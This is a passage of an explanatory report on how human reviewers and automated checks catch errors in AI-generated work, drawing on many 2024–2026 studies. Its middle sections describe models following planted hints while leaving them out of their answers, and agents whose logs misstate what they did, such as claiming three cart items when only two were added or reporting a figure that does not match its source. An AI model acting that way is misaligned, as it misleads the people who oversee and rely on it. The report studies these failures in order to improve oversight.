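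Citations can have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer multiple-choice questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with an AI answer and its cited sources. The AI's errors occurred naturally in the output of the model, Llama 4 Scout. The doctors judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

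The AI's help raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. In 48 cases, a doctor had answered correctly and the AI's answer was wrong. Of these, doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

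The sample is small, and the study can't show that the citations caused the doctors to change their minds. Some may have found the AI's answer convincing first and then read the sources less critically. Either way, writing down the right answer beforehand didn't stop most of them from abandoning it. A passage can also appear to support an answer that is wrong for the patient, perhaps because it describes a different form of the disease or comes from an old guideline. Reading the surrounding text and checking the source's version are meant to catch these problems.

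*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to automated systems, grows as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. This fits the CSIRO result, in which explanations misled people much more on summaries than on simple facts.

Researchers who check other researchers' work may be susceptible as well. In an experiment by Brodeur and others, teams tried to reproduce the results of published studies and find their errors. Teams with AI assistance had no measurable advantage over teams without it, and the assistance was associated with finding fewer major errors. ("How people trace the reasoning behind a conclusion" covers checks of an analysis as opposed to a single claim.)

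The usual remedy is a warning, but there is little evidence that general warnings work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as shopping, medical decisions and answering questions. In one, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took its advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising and improved error checking in three kinds of task. Telling a CV reviewer "this tool often drops words like 'basic'" would therefore probably help more than "check carefully".

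Blanchard and colleagues also found that explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong ones. This is compatible with the seemingly contrary result from the skin-disease study, because a source helps when readers see that it doesn't support the answer but can mislead them when they wrongly think it does. Most of the studies measured only whether people relied on the answer, so they can't show whether someone who accepted an error didn't open the source or misread it. A firm would need to know which, because training people to read sources better won't help those who never open them.

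### Tired reviewers and rare errors

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to judge whether news articles were genuine and whether a person or a machine had written them. Accuracy fell after about 30 judgements in a row. But the 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements, an average of about two each, so no more than about 40 people can have gone beyond 30. *Industrialized Deception* (2026), which reports on the same project, found that detection of fake news fell by 10.2 percentage points under sustained exposure, and that people who became more suspicious did not become more accurate.

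Neither publication shows how long someone can check claims against a source well. Judging news by its feel is a different task, and Takano's limit of about two and a half hours was a precaution. The study did not measure whether accuracy fell within a session. Even with the limit, Takano once approved a rewritten CV without making the corrections.

Rare errors cause a different problem, because a reviewer who seldom finds anything has reason to look less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a test of this, though with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in place of a person. The instructions valued each lookup at three minutes of work and each escaped error at ten hours. A full check of a draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worth doing if the chance of an error in the draft was above this threshold:

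27 minutes / 600 minutes = 4.5%

In 40 pairs of drafts, the true error rate was 30%. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the model made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft. In a separate test, the researchers fixed the number of lookups and gave the model 25 faulty drafts at each setting. It caught 32% of them with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

The model's choice was sensible for the 3% error rate it was given, because a full check isn't worth the effort at that rate, but the rate was false. Human reviewers usually estimate the error rate from experience, and a run of correct claims can make their estimate too low, much as the first ten correct suggestions were meant to win the radiologists' trust.

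People can also miss rare errors even when they are still looking for them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. For example, people searching X-ray images of luggage miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. The same plausibly happens when people compare claims with sources, but none of the studies of people described here tested this by varying the error rate.

Both the CSIRO participants and the radiologists saw wrong answers about 30% of the time once the errors began. In the cardiology answers that Masimov and colleagues checked, only about 5% of claims were wrong, so the catch rates from the CSIRO and radiology experiments are probably too high for work of that quality. The size of the overestimate is unknown and also depends on whether flags direct the reviewer to the right claims (see "How automated checks and human review work together").

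## How people trace the reasoning behind a conclusion

A recommendation can be wrong even when every fact in it matches its source, because the conclusion may depend on something missing from the draft. A reviewer therefore has to check the steps from the facts to the conclusion as well as the facts.

### Testing a recommendation link by link

Suppose an AI system advises a delivery firm (an invented example) that has to replace its 50 diesel vans:

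"Each van drives 100 km a day, 250 days a year. An electric van costs the same to lease as a diesel one. Charging at the depot costs $8 less per 100 km than diesel. The firm should therefore lease 50 electric vans, which will save $100,000 a year."

The three facts are true and the arithmetic is right, so the draft would pass a citation lookup, a claim check and a recalculation. But the depot's electricity connection can't charge 50 vans in one night. A reviewer can discover this by writing down everything that must be true for the conclusion to hold and checking each item.

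| Part of the argument | Content | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | Each van drives 100 km a day, 250 days a year | Mileage records | True |
| Premise | Both kinds of van cost the same to lease | Leasing quotes | True |
| Premise | Charging costs $8 less per 100 km | Fuel bills and electricity tariff | True |
| Calculation | 50 × 250 × $8 = $100,000 | Recalculate | Correct |
| Unstated assumption | A van can finish its route on one charge | Manufacturer's range, 250 km | True |
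| Unstated assumption | The depot can charge 50 vans overnight | Capacity of the connection | False |
| Inference | The firm should lease 50 electric vans | Does it follow from the lines above? | No |

The hardest part is writing down the two assumptions, because the draft doesn't state them. Asking how the advice could fail even if all the stated facts are true helps to identify them. The vans' batteries might run out on the road, or they might still be half empty in the morning. Each possible failure points to an assumption to test.

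Part of a conclusion can still hold when one of its assumptions is false. If each van's daily route uses 25 kilowatt-hours and the depot has 50 kilowatts to spare for ten hours a night, the depot can charge (50 × 10) / 25 = 20 vans. The firm could lease 20 electric vans and save $40,000 a year, or find out what a larger connection would cost.

### Three records of the same work

The reviewer may have up to three records of how the AI system reached its conclusion. The first is the argument in the deliverable, which the client will read. The second is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In the van example, it might include "no data on the depot's connection, assume it is sufficient", which would lead a reviewer to the problem. The third is the log, which lists the system's searches, the pages it opened, its tool calls (instructions to other software)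 and the results. If the log contains no search for the connection's capacity and no document that gives it, the system had no evidence on that point, whatever appears in its written reasoning.

The log is better evidence of what the system did because ordinary software records the actions and results as they happen. But many logs also contain the model's own descriptions of its actions. In a study of people supervising a web agent, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). A reviewer should therefore rely on the screenshot or the tool's reply where there is one.

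Written reasoning can sometimes explain a choice that a log only records. For example, a log may show that an agent opened two market forecasts and used the higher one, but not why.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers test written reasoning by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model chooses the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and others at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

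Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. The rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

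A second analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have seen no words related to the hint in about two thirds of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which did best in the first study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer 92.5% of the time.

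The word search counts "source" or "pattern" as a reference to certain hints even if the word refers to something else, and it misses paraphrases. Planted hints in exam questions also differ greatly from what might influence a consultant's report, such as a client's obvious preference for one option. Still, the results suggest that a dubious step in written reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but that reasoning that looks sound is weak evidence that nothing else affected the conclusion.

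### Right verdicts that rest on wrong steps

Checking only whether a conclusion is right can also miss bad reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) studies models that look for security flaws in code. In one example, the model correctly reported a "use-after-free" flaw, in which a program uses memory it has already released, but put it in the wrong place. Its reasoning relied on an outdated comment and the assumption that an earlier function released the memory. A developer who fixed only the line the model named would have left the real flaw in the program.

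Two security experts read explanations that four recent models wrote for 64 pairs of functions, each pair a flawed version and its repaired version. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of the explanations relied on claims about code or conventions that nobody could verify from the code supplied.

Hu and colleagues' checker, VERA, has the model fill in a structured form instead of writing prose. The form lists the variables and operations, each change in program state, the kinds of flaw found and the verdict. VERA then checks the form in eight stages. Five use fixed rules, two use a language model, and the one that checks the verdict uses both.

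To test the checks, the researchers planted errors in forms that Claude Sonnet 5 had filled in. They also gave the forms to AI judges, which answered the same eight questions without any rules. Each cell in the table gives recall, then the false-alarm rate, as a range across five kinds of security flaw. A false alarm occurs when a stage flags a form whose planted error belongs to a different stage.

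| What the stage checks | VERA | GPT-4.1 as judge | Mistral Large as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations match the code | 53–68%, 0% | 53–75%, 3–15% | 98–100%, 0–2% |
| No claim rests on an outside assumption | Uses a model | 25–47%, 3–12% | 90–100%, 0–9% |
| Each step is on a declared path through the code | 100%, 0% | 68–75%, 0–3% | 99–100%, 9–26% |
| No step relies on code that never runs | 44–91%, 0% | 20–35%, 0% | 100%, 15–22% |
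| No step is missing | 59–71%, 0% | 10–44%, 2–11% | 94–100%, 0–1% |
| Each change of state is right and in order | 100%, 1–5% | 0–50%, 5–16% | 100%, 0–1% |
| Two names for the same memory stay in step | Uses a model | 0–33%, 2–9% | 50–100%, 1–6% |
| The verdict agrees with the steps | 100%, 0–2% | 86–100%, 0% | 89–100%, 14–19% |

The rules clearly beat GPT-4.1 at finding missing steps and wrong changes of state, and they almost never raised a false alarm. Hu and colleagues conclude that VERA matches or outperforms the AI judge at every stage that relies mainly on rules, but their figures for Mistral contradict this. Mistral caught far more errors than the rules in the first stage and in the check for missing steps, with hardly any false alarms, though it flagged too much in other stages. A third judge, DeepSeek-V3, had false-alarm rates of up to 38%. All three judges are well behind the best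 current models.

The stage that checks for outside assumptions is the most relevant to the van example. It needs a language model because no rule can recognise an unsupported premise in ordinary prose. GPT-4.1 missed more than half of these errors. Mistral had high recall, but that may not carry over to the van example, because the planted assumptions were written into the form, whereas the advice on vans never mentions the depot's connection.

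Hu and colleagues then ran the rule-based checks on thousands of forms from six models. The checks flagged right and wrong verdicts about equally often:

| Fault flagged | Share of right verdicts | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict conflicts with the steps | 64% | 59% |
| Wrong variables or operations | 51% | 48% |
| Wrong change of state | 39% | 39% |
| Missing step | 31% | 31% |
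| Undeclared path | 23% | 22% |

These flags come from VERA, so they include its mistakes. A model could also reason well and then fill in the form badly. The paper's headline claim that AI judges miss 87% of reasoning flaws has the same problem. It is based on an AI judge that read ordinary prose explanations and found no error in 86.8% of the cases VERA had flagged, which is a miss rate only if VERA was right each time.

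Flawed reasoning steps matter even when the verdict is right, because the same steps can produce a wrong verdict on other code. In 57% of 777 pairs of flawed and repaired code, VERA found that the verdict conflicted with the steps for both versions. The models seem to have responded to how the code looked, whether or not it contained the flaw.

### Checking an agent's log against its task

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks logs of agents using websites. In one case, an agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performs. The agent opened a research paper whose abstract gives an improvement of "+2.8%" on a measure of caption quality, but reported "+6.2%". The mistake isn't visible from the answer alone, but the program could compare the two numbers because the log contains a screenshot of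 the abstract.

The program, called the Universal Verifier, works in five main steps.

1. It turns the task into a list of separate requirements before it sees what the agent did, so that it can't tailor them to the result.
2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each requirement and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the requirements twice, once from the agent's text and actions alone and once with the screenshots. A difference between the scores can expose an invented claim.
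4. It looks for side effects, such as a product that the agent put in a shopping cart when the user had only asked for a comparison.
5. It judges the process and the outcome separately. An agent stopped by a login page may have done everything right and still failed the task.

The scoring is also meant to identify the step where the reasoning went wrong. One agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth correctly. The verifier took off points for the choice but not for the lookup. The models in the HaluCheck test also had difficulty finding the first wrong step in an agent's record.

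Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts on outcomes with labels from their own experts on 140 runs and from outside annotators on 106. They treat success as the positive result, so their "false positives" are failures that the verifier missed. In the table, a failed run is instead the error to catch.

| Verifier | Model | Recall, own experts | False-alarm rate, own experts | Recall, outside annotators | False-alarm rate, outside annotators |
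|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 99% | 32% | 92% | 31% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 78% | 33% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 93% | 57% | 74% | 29% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 55% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 90% | 44% | 72% | 18% |

The Universal Verifier let very few failures through, but it rejected nearly a third of successful runs. If only 5% of an agent's runs failed, about one in seven flagged runs would be an actual failure, based on the rates from the first set.

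The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is based on labels that outside annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. On those labels, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between two annotators. On the labels they gave before seeing the verdict, the verifier's kappa with them was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful.

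Seeing the verdict led annotators to change 34 judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. Some had clearly missed real failures. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche because the agent had set all the right filters, then saw a cheaper car in the results. The annotator concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step". But people also defer to machine verdicts stated with confidence, as the radiologists did with false ratings, and the study can't separate corrections from deference.

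### How well people check logs

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants had an agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

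The second study tested three ways of summarising a log. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list resembles the premise-by-premise method. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

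In the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the matching places in the log and compared this linked log with an ordinary one.

| | Ordinary log | Log with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
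| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't state the counts in the third and fourth rows, but they follow from its published averages. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. The list didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident about the ones they missed.

One likely reason is that the list repeated the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the researchers marked it with a green tick. Writing the list from the task first, as the Universal Verifier does, would avoid this problem, but the researchers didn't test that.

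Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 agent logs averaging about 12 steps and found that only a quarter of the steps contained evidence for the answer. Their software picks out the relevant pages and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place, which an ordinary link often loses. Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half of them wrong, and could always consult the complete log.

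People who reached the right answer took an average of 168 seconds with the ordinary display and 130 seconds with the software. In nearly a quarter of these ordinary-display trials, they skipped the agent's answer and began by redoing the task themselves. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 61% of trials with the ordinary display and 68% with the software, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. The software also missed 14% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, so a reviewer who looks only at the pages it selects may miss evidence they need.

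Both experiments used short web tasks with a limit of about five minutes per answer, while an agent can take hundreds of steps on a longer assignment. There seem to be no studies of how quickly or accurately lawyers, auditors or analysts check such logs. There also seem to be none comparing how many faulty conclusions reviewers find when one group gets only the deliverable, another also gets the written reasoning, and a third gets the log.

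## How automated checks and human review work together

Every check misses some errors, and so does every reviewer, but the client receives only the errors that all of them miss. The number of those errors depends on how much the misses overlap and how carefully the reviewer reads the text that the software didn't flag.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose that one check catches a share *a* of the errors and a second catches a share *b*. The first leaves 1 − *a* of them. If the checks are independent, so that an error the first one missed is no harder than any other for the second, the second leaves 1 − *b* of those. Together they catch:

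combined recall = 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Two independent checks with 60% recall would catch 84% of errors, and a third would bring the total to almost 94%.

In practice the misses overlap, because an error subtle enough to get past one check is often subtle enough to get past another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) sets out the limits. The share of false claims that both checks accept can't exceed the miss rate of the better check. It can't fall below the product of the two miss rates either, unless each check tends to catch what the other misses. Two checks with 60% recall will therefore normally catch between 60% and 84% together. The paper measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in two models' verdicts, where 0 means independent. For two checks with the same miss rate *m* and correlation *ρ*:

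share missed by both = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.4 and *ρ* = 0.25, this gives 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22, so combined recall is 78%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the correlation is substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. A firm that pairs two leading models from the same developer may therefore gain less than it expects.

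*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two fresh sessions of the same model together caught 42.7% of the errors. One such session plus a review by another developer's model caught 56.7%. But this pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap outside model, did no better than the model that wrote the work.

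The benefit of adding more checks of the same kind shrinks quickly. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a system that releases an answer only if every check accepts it. In the example, half of the answers are wrong before any checks, and each check accepts all correct answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers among those released, if checks are independent | The same, with a correlation of 0.3 |
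|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

A firm that ran five checks and assumed they missed errors independently would underestimate its error rate by a factor of 20. The errors that reach the fifth check are the ones the first four missed, so they are much harder to catch than average. If every check of a given kind misses the same one error in ten, no number of such checks will catch more than 90%. These results come from theory and simulated data, but Han cites an experiment in which nine leading AI judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Han recommends making the checks more different from one another by changing the model family, the evidence or the type of tool. For example, a program that recalculates figures is unlikely to miss many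 of the same errors as a model that judges prose.

### Flags from any check or only from all

A firm with two checks can send the reviewer every passage that either check flags, or only those that both flag. The table shows the results of both rules for 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, using two independent checks that each have 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Rule | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision | Errors left unflagged |
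|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 30 | 95 | 24% | 20 |
| Flag if either marks it | 42 | about 180 | 19% | 8 |
| Flag only if both mark it | 18 | about 10 | 65% | 32 |

The either-check rule suits work where a missed error has serious consequences, provided the reviewer has time for the false alarms. Litvak's pooled AI reviewers used this rule and caught 93 of 100 planted errors, though Litvak did not measure false alarms. Requiring checks to agree suits a reviewer with little time. Overlap weakens both rules, since checks also share false alarms. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, 56% of the distinct claims flagged under all four retrieval set-ups were real hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one.

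Requiring two checks to agree takes less work if the second looks only at what the first one flagged. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to label mistakes in the logs of AI agents that operate phones. A detector read ten screenshots at a time and flagged the steps where the agent seemed to have gone wrong. A verifier then compared each flagged step with the screen that followed. The verifier raised precision from 87.2% to 90.8% and lowered recall from 51.6% to 50.8%. At those rates, for every 1,000 real errors, the detector would flag 516 and raise about 76 false alarms. The verifier would then drop about 25 of the false alarms and eight of the real errors.

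The second stage can't recover an error that the first one missed, so recall stays near 50%. Lim and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to restart agents from the moment of their first mistake. For them, a missed mistake meant losing only one example, whereas a false label would have spoiled every experiment that started from it. In a client report, a missed error is worse than a false alarm. Recall also ranged from 38% to 70% depending on which agent had made the mistakes, so a firm that changes its AI system can't assume that its checks will catch as many errors as before.

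The first stage can instead be tuned to flag too much. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, describes a detector that caught almost everything, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, depending on the version of the system. It often flagged refusals to answer and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then reread every flagged answer and kept only the flags for contradictions and unsupported additions. This filter made sense for counting hallucinations, but it would hide omissions from a reviewer who needs to know about them.

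Another option is to rank the passages by how suspicious they look and have the reviewer read as far down the list as time allows. *PremiseCheck* (2026) simulated this for peer reviews of language-technology papers, in which 4.8% of the comments contained a factual error. Among the 5% of comments that its software ranked most suspicious, only about 10% to 14% contained an error, which is two to three times the rate in comments picked at random. A reviewer who read the three most suspicious comments on each paper would have found an error in 40% of the cases where the paper's reviews contained one.

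### Fifty errors and one reviewer

How the reviewer handles the flags can matter more than how the firm combines its checks. In a hypothetical case, a report contains 50 errors, and the software flags 30. Without the software, a person finds 30 of the 50, about the share of errors that Takano removed from AI-written CVs. With the software, the person fixes 27 of the 30 flagged errors and wrongly dismisses three. The total number fixed then depends on how many of the 20 unflagged errors the person finds.

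| How the person reads the unflagged text | Unflagged errors found | Total fixed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software, whole report read | – | 30 | 20 |
| As carefully as without software | 12 | 39 | 11 |
| Hurriedly | 2 | 29 | 21 |
| Not at all | 0 | 27 | 23 |

With the same software and the same person, the result ranges from nine more errors fixed to three fewer. In general, if the check has recall *a*, the person fixes a share *c* of the errors it flags and finds a share *u* of the others:

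combined recall = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

The reviewer has to find at least three of the 20 unflagged errors (15%) for the software to do no harm, but a reviewer who trusts the software has little reason to look for them.

Even the total of 39 is optimistic, because it holds only if unflagged errors are no harder for the person to find than flagged ones. Suppose that, of the 30 errors the person finds alone, 22 are ones the software would also flag and eight are ones it would miss. The person would then find eight errors, not 12, by reading the unflagged text carefully, and the total would be 35.

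### Where reviewers look when software has gone first

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran an experiment close to this case. They planted problems in small programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from scratch, and a third started from a GPT-4 review, which listed 42% of the planted problems on average. The last third started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

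The median review found 50% of the planted problems, with or without GPT-4's help. Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of its points on average but added few of the planted problems it had missed. As a group, they also covered less of the code, commenting on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who started from nothing. GPT-4 did not save them time, and the extra problems they reported were mostly minor. Developers given a complete list of the planted problems usually reported all of them, so people do act on good flags. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own, but did not test that order.

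GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would list more of the problems. Reviewers would then find more in total, but they would still pay less attention to the rest of the code. Spelling and grammar checkers had a similar effect. When 65 students edited a business letter in Word 2003, the stronger writers left in about twice as many of the errors the checker didn't mark when it was on as when it was off.

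Flags can also lead people to report many more faults. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied 15-second video ads that their company generates from online product pages. AI judges flag faults such as a garbled label or an extra pocket on a pair of trousers, and a person accepts or rejects each flag. On 60 ads, reviewers who saw the flags marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same ads without flags marked it as wrong in 26%. One of the two had already reviewed the ads with flags, and that reviewer's rate fell from 57% to 19%.

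Nobody established which of these scenes were faulty, so the extra marks could be defects that people would otherwise have missed or false alarms that they accepted. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's flags, but only 46% of its flags were correct on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. The gap doesn't prove that the reviewers were too trusting, because the ads under review probably had more faults than that set, which would make a larger share of the flags correct.

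The same study suggests that catching an unflagged fault depends heavily on who reviews the scene. Among product faults in scenes that several reviewers saw, 26 of the 29 that the judge had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 that it had flagged. Flags may also help against fatigue. Without them, one reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while the same person's rate with flags stayed between 50% and 61%.

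Softer signals, such as showing the model's uncertainty, seem to do little. In an experiment with difficult medical questions, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people were right 65.7% of the time with plain AI answers and 61.7% to 64.8% of the time when they also saw the model's uncertainty. The differences were not significant. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton warn in *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds* (2021) that a very sensitive detector can raise so many false alarms that users ignore it, which may leave more errors than a less sensitive detector would. A firm that lowers the cut-off to flag 40 of the 50 errors gains nothing if the reviewer then fixes only half of those.

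### How much checking is worth its cost

*Counting the Bandages* models checking as a search that takes time. A draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is one, the reviewer needs *κ* minutes on average to find it, and the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*). An error the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to fix, and one the reviewer misses takes *c* minutes of someone's time later.

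At the start of the review, one minute of checking has a chance of about *q*/*κ* of finding an error, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The minute is worth spending if *q* × (*c* − *R*) / *κ* is greater than 1, so checking pays only when the error rate is above this threshold:

*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten minutes, and dealing with a missed one takes ten hours, the threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%.

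Above the threshold, the best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q* / *q*†). This is about 12 minutes per draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, and less than one minute if 1% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Within this range, a better AI system saves the reviewer time but leaves the client with just as many errors. Making errors quicker to find, for example by showing the source passage beside the claim, lowers the threshold, so fewer errors reach the client.

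In the model, if 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer thinks only 1% are, errors escape in 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as if the reviewer knew the true rate. Including the later damage, this underestimate loses 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes, so a reviewer who is unsure is better off overestimating it. The model assumes that each draft has at most one error, that there are no false alarms, and that searching longer always makes finding an error slightly more likely.

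Lijo, the paper's author, tested the effect of a wrong belief about the error rate in 540 sessions with AI agents and no people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs containing figures from companies' filings, and it looked up far less when its instructions put the error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%. With the true rate, it let no errors through. With the false rate, it let errors through in nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%), out of 12 that were faulty, and it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. Under the time values set in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in escaped errors.

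Whenever the AI reviewer opened a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it missed errors only because it didn't open those lines. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. A firm that uses AI reviewers should therefore not reassure them about the quality of the drafts unless it has measured that quality. Whether people respond the same way remains untested.

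### A simulation of food-benefit payments

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates how well automated checks and human review could work together in SNAP, a large public programme that helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost, so many want staff to recheck cases before paying benefits. The paper's simulation compares three ways of directing those rechecks: a statistical model that ranks cases by risk, AI flags that point to a specific discrepancy, and both together.

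The payment errors come from real government audits, but no AI system read any case files. The AI's performance, and that of the staff, is assumed:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Errors visible in the documents that the AI flags | 80% |
| Flags that mark real errors | 80% |
| Time to review one flag | 5 minutes |
| Real flagged errors that staff then correct | 80% |
| Time to search one part of a case without a flag | 10 minutes |
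| Chance that such a search corrects the errors there | 50% |

Staff also do not search any flagged case for problems beyond its flags, as in the last row of the 50-error table.

Under these assumptions, 27 of the 49 jurisdictions (48 states and Washington, D.C.) start at or above 6%. Combined review brings 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk ranking alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both combined review and risk ranking alone succeed, risk ranking alone typically costs about seven times as much. The exception to combined review's success is Washington, D.C., where it would have to remove 57% of error dollars but removes 55%, partly because nobody looks for further errors in flagged cases.

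Part of the sevenfold saving comes directly from the assumptions that checking a flag takes half as long as an ordinary search and succeeds more often. The saving held in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the review times, the detection rate and the staff's success, but precision stayed at 80% in all these tests. That is high compared with 47% in the cardiology study and 46% for the ad company's product judge. At 80% precision, staff spend just over six minutes on flags for each real error, and at 40% they would spend twelve and a half, so the result is best treated as a reason to run a pilot.

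### Figures from pipelines in use

The few published error rates for checks in commercial use seem to come mainly from the companies that build them. Some of these companies, such as GPTZero, publish recall but no false-alarm rate. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a tool that looks for hallucinations in AI-written comments on code, and reports precision and recall of 85% in tests. For live use, it reports only how well the tool agreed with developers' preferences, with scores of up to 0.67, which don't show how many hallucinations the tool missed.

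Agarwaal and colleagues published enough about their ad company's judges to calculate both rates. In each case, people labelled the items without seeing the judge's output.

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 26 of 29 (90%) | 30 of 91 (33%) | 46% |
| Pronunciation | 28 of 43 (65%) | 62 of 165 (38%) | 31% |
| Caption placement | 15 of 39 (38%) | 115 of 491 (23%) | 12% |
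| Caption relevance | 4 of 11 (36%) | 47 of 519 (9%) | 8% |

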